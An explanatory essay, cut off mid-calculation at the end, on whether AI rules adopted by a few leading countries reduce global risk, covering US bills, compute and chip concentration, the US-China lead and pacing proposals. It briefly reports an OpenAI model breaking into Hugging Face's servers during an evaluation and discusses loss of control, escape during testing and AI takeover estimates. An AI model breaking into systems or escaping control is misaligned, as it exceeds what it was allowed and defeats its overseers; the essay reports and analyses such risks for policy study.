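# Are partial AI governance measures worthwhile when a few countries lead in AI?

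## What is a partial measure, and why is its worth disputed?

A partial measure in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is a rule or commitment that leaves out some of the countries, companies or activities that create the risk it addresses. Almost every existing rule on advanced AI is partial, because governments have mostly acted alone or settled for voluntary promises from companies. Supporters think these rules are worth having because they reduce a danger that nobody can yet remove. Critics reply that the dangerous work will continue elsewhere, possibly under less careful developers.

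One example is the American AI Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of powerful models would have to give the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, access to each model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If Congress passed the bill, an American company might have to wait two months and change its model, while a Chinese company releasing a comparable model at home would answer only to Chinese rules.

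### Frontier AI, compute and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose system can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as playing chess. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts. The report found that costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

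Much of that money buys compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run AI models. Lawmakers like to measure models by compute because they can count it, and many American bills apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it use more compute while it works on an answer, and a threshold on training compute does not account for that gain.

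Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Researchers and poorer countries benefit a good deal from open-weight models. But users can remove the safeguards more easily, the developer cannot see what they do with the model, and nobody can recall the copies. National borders also matter less, because releasing the model in one country lets people use it in countries whose laws would have forbidden the release.

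### The risks at issue

Misuse is using AI to do deliberate harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks or attacks with biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI model had, on its own, broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The incident fell far short of loss of control, but more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will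 China follow suit* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

Competition can also reduce caution. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and governments face a similar choice when they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions. If everyone cuts testing to keep up, the result is a race to the bottom.

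Gaps in a rule matter differently for each of these risks. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, wherever its developer is based. Loss of control could also begin at a single careless laboratory. In a race, the gap helps cause the risk, because developers covered by the rule want to hurry when a competitor is not covered.

### Partial by country, by company or activity, and by strictness

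Some measures are partial because they are adopted by only some countries. The European Union's AI Act is the law of 27 member states, and its drafters foresaw that companies might try to avoid it by operating from outside. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to sidestep the Act, quotes a passage from the preamble that extends the Act to providers based elsewhere if their systems' output is meant for use in the Union. This is a market-access rule, which foreign companies must follow to sell in the regulating country. It still doesn't cover developers that keep their products out of the Union.

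Other measures are partial because they cover only certain companies or activities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill based on a framework it published in June 2026. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This narrow scope is deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, because they produce the most sophisticated systems, and leave narrow systems and particular uses to other rules. Lawmakers can also limit a measure by activity. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July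 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, while companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

A measure is partial by strictness when it demands little of the companies it covers or makes compliance voluntary. According to MeriTalk's summary, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer may let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The order expressly rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

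Real laws tend to combine these gaps. California's S.B. 53 is one state's law, puts duties only on developers, and makes outside audits optional, requiring developers only to disclose whether they had one. Laws are this narrow partly because broader bills struggle to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the heaviest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, that would also have bound compute providers and auditors and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. At the federal level, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a month after the midterm elections, that voters seemed to want action on AI but that its form was still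 uncertain. Legislators therefore often have to choose between a partial measure and none.

### Displacement and loss of the lead

The two main objections to partial measures often turn up in the same speech, but they rest on different facts.

The displacement objection is that regulation pushes work abroad. A company may relocate or train its models in a foreign data centre to take advantage of weaker rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. Or it may stay and do less, while a foreign competitor does the work instead. Leakage is the share of the regulated activity that moves abroad or is replaced there. If work abroad is as risky as work at home, a rule with 30 per cent leakage keeps 70 per cent of its effect. If work abroad is twice as risky because safeguards are weaker, the rule does more harm than good once leakage passes 50 per cent.

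*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting access to AI shifts risk elsewhere, and cites US export controls since 2022 as evidence. Companies have also warned that they might leave. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might quit the European Union if regulation there became too heavy. Because OpenAI is an American company, this would have withdrawn a product from Europeans without necessarily moving any frontier development. Abiri also quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning to the White House that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but that warning concerned a shortage of energy, not safety rules. The objection depends on whether chips, electricity, staff and customers are available somewhere with weaker rules.

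A country can lose its lead without any company moving abroad, because regulated companies slow down and rivals that were never under the rule overtake them. In this argument, a country's lead is how many months earlier its best models reached the level that another country's best models have now. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, but argued in the same testimony that an American pause would only hand the technology's power to adversaries. Speakers at a 2026 hearing called a decisive lead over Beijing essential, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

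A rival can gain customers as well as capability. US senators warned that sudden, opaque limits on access to American models create an opening for China, because buyers who cannot rely on those models will hedge with Chinese or other foreign ones (Fortune, 2026). Low prices also lead buyers to switch to foreign models.

This objection is an argument about safety only if the rule causes a delay long enough to matter and whoever overtakes will be less careful. Both premises can be disputed. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's position in the race. Around the same time, leaders of some of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Abiri doubts that there is a durable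 lead to protect, because AI capabilities spread so fast. He also sees similar reasoning in Beijing, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict content controls and security assessments but dropped the draft's blanket licensing. Each government can thus cite the other as a reason to hold back on regulation.

An answer to one of these objections may not answer the other. A market-access rule still binds a company that moves abroad if it wants to sell at home, but it doesn't bind a Chinese developer serving Chinese customers. Conversely, an American company could evade a domestic rule by training its models in a friendly country, but this would not help China gain on the United States.

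### Without a monopoly, can national rules work?

*International Governance*, from the textbook by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, goes further and denies that individual countries can regulate AI effectively domestically. Its main reason is that no country has a monopoly on development. If the United States adopted strict rules, developers in countries with laxer ones could still build and release a system that endangers everyone. This objection is stronger than the others because it would hold even if no company relocated and no country lost its lead. The textbook adds that the harms cross borders, and that governments afraid of falling behind will hesitate to regulate first.

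CeSIA argues that national rules are not enough alone, but its neighbouring chapter, *National Governance*, presents them as necessary because companies' self-regulation does not sufficiently protect the public. The international chapter also describes how EU rules can spread, either because companies find it cheaper to apply one standard everywhere or because other governments copy the law. Since no country has a monopoly, one country acting alone cannot bring the risk to zero. How much of the risk one or two countries could remove depends on how much of the dangerous work happens there.

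The opposing claim is that when only a few countries can build frontier systems, rules in those few cover most of the danger, and the consent of some 190 other governments matters much less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expresses doubts about restrictions but accepts that only a few countries have the compute, energy supply and technical talent that the frontier demands. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which the United States and China together produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once proposed international inspections for every compute cluster above an extremely high threshold, and guessed that there might be five such clusters in the world.

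Some who hold this view want the two leading powers to deal with each other directly. Before the US-China AI dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged officials from both countries to take up the risk of losing control of frontier models, despite their rivalry. Others point to how international regimes usually begin. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive agreement on a new technology, and that the regimes for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical steps.

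The claim depends on what "few" means. A rule in the United States alone leaves out China's developers, so covering most of the frontier requires action in both countries, though not necessarily a treaty. Even if only a few developers build these models, many people may be able to use them. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Rules that bind only the developers of the closed models might therefore keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available for some months, until someone not bound by the rules published a model that had it.

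## How concentrated is frontier AI, and in what?

American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, and American companies own most of the chips that train and run them. But a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all the advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only a Dutch company can build. The share of frontier AI that a rule covers therefore depends on both what the rule regulates and which countries adopt it.

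### Leading models and companies

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by its own capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points in late November 2026. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had models in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

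China comes closer to the United States on a count of major models, regardless of which is best. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists 50 major models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Other countries hardly compete at this level. The writer Dror Poleg used Epoch's database to divide the estimated training compute of frontier models by country, and found that nearly all of it belonged to the United States and China.

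### AI data centres

Compute is more concentrated than the number of models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

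OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list. Epoch AI notes that they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rule on large data centres would therefore fall mostly on a few cloud companies, while a rule on frontier models would fall on the developers that rent from them.

China's largest sites are small by comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

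The Chinese totals are less certain than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch's researchers made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of their resale inside China. The two ranges overlapped substantially, but the top of the overall range is still more than five times the bottom.

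### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that supply the large majority of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Huawei is the only Chinese company among them, and Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its individual chips also lag behind Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and moves 4 terabytes of data a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 has twice the memory and moves at least 19 terabytes a second.

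The American designers mostly don't manufacture their own chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that almost all advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Huawei has relied on TSMC too. Its large 2025 server system used Taiwanese wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, and memory from Samsung in South Korea. China's own manufacturer, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and those chips perform worse.

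Only ASML, a Dutch company, has managed to make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. China is also short of the very fast memory that AI chips require. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Huawei could use Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips, and covered the rest from stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

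Japan's role is less visible because it mainly supplies materials. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous and unsourced online chart, puts Japan's world share at 55 per cent for silicon wafers, 70 per cent for photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on chips) and, through Tokyo Electron, 15 per cent for chipmaking equipment. It puts Taiwan's share of advanced AI chips at more than 90 per cent. These numbers are rough guides at best, though the Taiwanese share is consistent with what the AI Futures Project writes.

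Because of this supply chain, a country that wants to govern AI through chips needs help from abroad. The United States has leverage over TSMC because TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies, but it needed the Dutch government to help keep ASML's best machines out of China. The chain is also fragile. Epoch modelled a Taiwan crisis, among other shocks, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor disruption as the United States.

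### Talent and money

Talent is the most evenly spread of these inputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. Many of them work in America, where they made up 35.7 per cent of top researchers there in 2025, according to Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI. Of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later.

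That last figure tracks people who had already settled in the United States, so it is weak evidence about new graduates. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top researchers are staying in China. But those who stay join much smaller companies. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Qian estimates that pay at leading Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level.

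China leads by a wide margin in AI patents and papers. Business Today reports that it had 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12.1 per cent for the United States, and 17.8 per cent of AI papers, compared with 7.6 per cent. Neither measure has much to do with who can train a frontier model. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that it needs chips to turn electricity into compute.

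Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the figure for China, which leaves out much state-backed funding. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Accounts differ on whether a shortage of money holds Chinese developers back. According to TIME, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, were short of both money and advanced chips.

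### How many months is the lead?

Epoch's Capabilities Index is the usual starting point for measuring America's lead over China in AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best predicts each AI model's results across benchmarks. Epoch then takes a Chinese model's score and checks how much earlier an American model first reached it. Since 2023 the lead has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

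The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), compared two indices just after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis gave 58 per cent of its weighting to agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Kimi K3 did very well. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 still trailed a model OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

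Public benchmarks also tend to overstate how well Chinese models perform. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that they were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories, possibly without meaning to, "teach to the test". A US government study in May 2026 found a gap similar to the one Ihle found on the secret tests.

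GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, mostly followed this pattern. It was about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, seven months behind on a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on a private test of common sense. Yet it beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on a new exam of office work that it could not have trained for. Public scores are still informative. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, on the successor model, argues that many laboratories buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, and that the resulting scores are real even if the Chinese model is probably narrower than its American rivals.

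The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The smallest estimates of the gap are based on test scores rather than months. Stanford's index described the gap as "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent in the autumn, after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for an Anthropic model. A gap in points is hard to convert into time, because when the best models score above 80 out of 100, their scores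 have little room to differ, and the last few points may take months to gain.

Rankings also change with new releases. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The gap would therefore have looked smaller in July than two months later.

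In November 2026 several reports pointed to a widening gap between American and Chinese models. Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and American companies had made distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, more difficult. Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag, previously three to six months, could grow to about nine if the new barriers hold, but the most recent measurement it cites, from Epoch, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The best Chinese model trailed first place by 18 points in Artificial Analysis's ranking, but part of that gap came from a new method that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

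Overall, a lead of about six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026, with a larger lead on unfamiliar tasks and a smaller one on coding. Scores also don't measure how much computing a model needs to reach an answer. In one comparison, a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens (the bits of text a model processes) as an OpenAI model to reach nearly the same result.

### Unreleased models and the time still needed

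Epoch dates each model by its public release, but companies often use their models internally for some time before that. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because, it argues, American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. The two months is a personal estimate, and a better one would require release records that companies don't publish.

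The date that matters depends on the risk. Outsiders can't misuse a model until its developer releases it, so the public release date is the right one for misuse. But a model could escape its developer's control during testing, or help build its successor, before it is released, so those risks begin when the model first works.

The seven-month figure is also a backward-looking gap, since it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present level.

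The difference was larger for Kimi K3. Its backward-looking gap didn't reflect Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3 was nowhere near that model's level. scaling01 extended the trend line for Chinese models and found that it would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. The trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a gap of a little under nine months. These forecasts assume that past rates continue, and the 11-month estimate had a range of about nine to 14 months. Still, a backward-looking gap of five months doesn't mean that China will have today's best American capabilities in five months.

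### Why the compute ratios differ

Estimates of America's advantage in compute measure different things and vary even more than estimates of its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the ratio at five to one. Astral Codex Ten's November 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from ten to one, and ChinaTalk uses 16 to one.

| US-to-China ratio | What it compares | Date | Source |
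|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips held by each country (75% and 15% of the world's) | 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| About 7 to 1 | AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 (72% and 10%) | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| About 10 to 1 | Each country's overall compute, as a round figure | November 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| About 16 to 1 | Compute available to each country's top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | December 2026 | ChinaTalk |
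| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | December 2026 | 80,000 Hours |

The five and the 16 can both be right, because comparing laboratories can give a very different answer from comparing countries. Frontier laboratories use only a minority of AI chips. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. 80,000 Hours presents the 16 as a ratio between countries, but ChinaTalk, which takes the number from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says it is between laboratories.

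The 50-to-one ratio must count chips by the nationality of the company that sells them, since most "American" chips are made in Taiwan. It is so much higher than the other ratios because China buys, rents and smuggles far more compute than it makes. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a supercomputer's location is a poor guide to who uses it, because customers can reach many of these machines remotely. Tencent rents chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. A count by location leaves that compute out of China's total. Counting by the owner's nationality also misses some compute, because Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's true total, that total is one and a half times the recorded one, and a recorded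 ten-to-one lead over China would shrink to a little under seven to one.

A country's share of AI compute also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the chips in Epoch's ownership data by the power they draw, and puts China's share of the world total at about 11 per cent. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's share would be smaller if measured by computing performance.

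None of these ratios is quite the right measure of the danger that one project pulls far ahead. The AI Futures Project imagined China pooling two-thirds of its chips in one national project, which would give that project 10 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. The American advantage would shrink to two to one or less. There is no sign in ChinaTalk's figures for December 2026 that China has done this.

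Distillation partly explains how China can stay within months of the frontier with so much less compute. Another reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that a chip shortage affects an individual training run less than it affects a whole AI industry. A country with few chips can set aside enough to train one strong model, but may then have too few left for other experiments or for serving millions of customers.

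### Is the concentration overstated or temporary?

One reason to think this concentration is overstated is that models spread after their developers release them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months. China's average lag on Epoch AI's index is longer, but that average goes back to 2023, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for an ordinary computer, but a company or government with a modest data centre could run it without asking permission.

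China's side of the frontier is also more crowded than America's. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. If that is right, an agreement that bound today's leading Chinese developers might miss next year's. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models on the Chinese market, but most are not near the frontier. The serious Chinese developers, according to 80,000 Hours, are a few technology giants and a handful of start-ups. All of them answer to the same government, so the number of companies matters less for a treaty than for a voluntary promise.

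The argument that concentration is temporary rests mainly on trends. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index the lines never crossed. Forecasts for chips point to continued concentration. Epoch expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease, so that Nvidia goes from having 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 to 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow over the same period, from nearly three times to nine. Combining the two 2028 ratios, Epoch thinks Huawei could produce only about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia by then if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch also found that the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented, and it expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the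 next few years.

The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its restrictions no better than it has so far, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. The US could also end the concentration sooner by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The US approved H200 sales that January, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying them, to protect China's own chip industry.

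## How can rules in a few countries lower the risk for all?

A rule in one country can protect people in others, because the worst AI accidents and attacks would probably cross borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, warns that even a well-governed country is exposed to failures in badly governed ones, since they share data, infrastructure and supply chains. But this exposure also means that if the United States made its frontier developers more careful, people in Brazil would be safer, even if their government had signed nothing.

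A rule can make the regulated work less dangerous, or slow it so that safety research has time to catch up. The rule can also lead to safety methods that others copy, bind foreign companies that want to sell in the country, and give later lawmakers evidence about what goes wrong and how much precautions cost.

### Less dangerous work

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers do. Whether someone can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. The developer is less likely to lose control of a model if it trains the model carefully, can see what the model is doing, and will hold it back when something looks wrong.

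A law can require better choices on most of these points. Amodei would have companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as an employee. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he runs one of the companies that would make those choices.

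A rule achieves less when companies already do what it requires. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such a rule does not slow the leading developers but does not make them much safer. It mainly forces less careful companies to catch up and stops careful ones from dropping their precautions later. This limits the effect of the state laws that CSIS found mostly mirror existing company practice.

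### Time for safety research

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Developers would have to spend that time on alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. They could also test models for longer and study what happens inside them.

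His later essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop future ones. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's model forecasts for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. AI would take over all AI research about two months later than without the rule, and nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. These are medians of very wide ranges.

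Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period. If it kept to this throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland predicts delays of about two weeks and four weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. A short pause in the work that drives progress can therefore gain more time than a long pause in other work.

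Opinions differ on how much a few months are worth. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75 per cent if hardly anyone makes an effort. Between these extremes, he considers a US government that secures one to three years for safety work, and a leading company that uses its lead of two to nine months. These are personal estimates. Because the scenarios differ in effort as well as time, nobody can use the estimates to work out the value of one more month.

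Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He still supports the waiting period and would make it longer. Both men think a domestic slowdown would help, but they disagree about whether it would be enough.

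### Methods that others can copy

Safety methods can spread in the same ways as other AI research. Abiri points out that researchers publish a great deal and take their expertise with them when they change jobs. A company that would never have paid to invent a better test for dangerous behaviour may use one once it is public.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says that other companies copy Anthropic's published safety techniques, and that competition for staff pushes them to match its practices. He has found that when recruits turn down another company and tell it that a particular practice drew them to Anthropic, that company soon takes more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of hiring, and it probably applies more to American companies competing for the same people than to developers in China.

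Other companies are most likely to copy safety measures that are cheap. They can run a published test at little cost, but they would lose revenue, as the leader does, if they held back a finished model for three months. A rule that makes companies invent better tests may therefore have more effect abroad than one that makes them delay releases.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic sets its example by racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. A law has less of this drawback, since a government can require good practice from companies wherever they stand in the race. Secrecy could also keep safety methods from spreading. *Cruxes on US lead* suggests restricting the publication of AI research to slow foreign progress, which would have this effect unless safety research were exempt.

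### Foreign sellers and customers

A country with few frontier developers can still influence foreign developers by setting rules for access to its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels Effect". A well-known case, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), is the EU's data protection regulation, which became a default standard for privacy.

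Rules in a few countries are more likely to make frontier AI safer elsewhere if they require changes to the model itself. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If European law makes the developer test the model for dangerous abilities and fix what it finds, customers everywhere get the safer model. If the law requires just a label or a filter on the model's answers, the developer can add it only in Europe.

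Governments can also reach foreign developers through the cloud companies that rent them computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers these companies as intermediaries for AI regulation, but warns that even a country with as large a share of the cloud market as the United States could drive providers and customers to places with weaker rules if it acts alone. Malicious actors and high-risk projects would also go where they face less scrutiny. If so, the work that leaves could become more dangerous.

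### Evidence for later rules

Even if only one country requires companies to report serious incidents, governments everywhere can learn from the published reports. Amodei wants companies to disclose such incidents publicly. *Cruxes on US lead* lists incident reporting and clearer legal liability among the measures that would not slow American AI progress, so the fear of losing the lead is a weak argument against either.

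A rule in force also shows how much regulation burdens developers. According to Abiri, advocates of deregulation assume that licensing, mandatory testing and disclosure delay developers enough to affect the AI race. He disputes this, citing companies that say well-designed rules make their work easier, and research that found environmental rules had mostly small effects on competitiveness. But direct evidence about the effects of AI rules has to come from places that have them.

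Differences between national rules help because researchers can compare the results. Bengio and colleagues list less regulatory experimentation as one of the drawbacks of international coordination, along with lost sovereignty and long negotiations. But a law may need several years to produce useful data, and the models it was written for will be obsolete by then.

### A simple account of the net effect

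To see when a partial measure does more good than harm, we can set the total risk from frontier work before the rule at 1. The rule covers a share *s* of that work and cuts the risk of the covered work that stays under it by a fraction *r*. A fraction *l* of the covered work leaks out of the rule's reach and becomes *k* times as risky as before.

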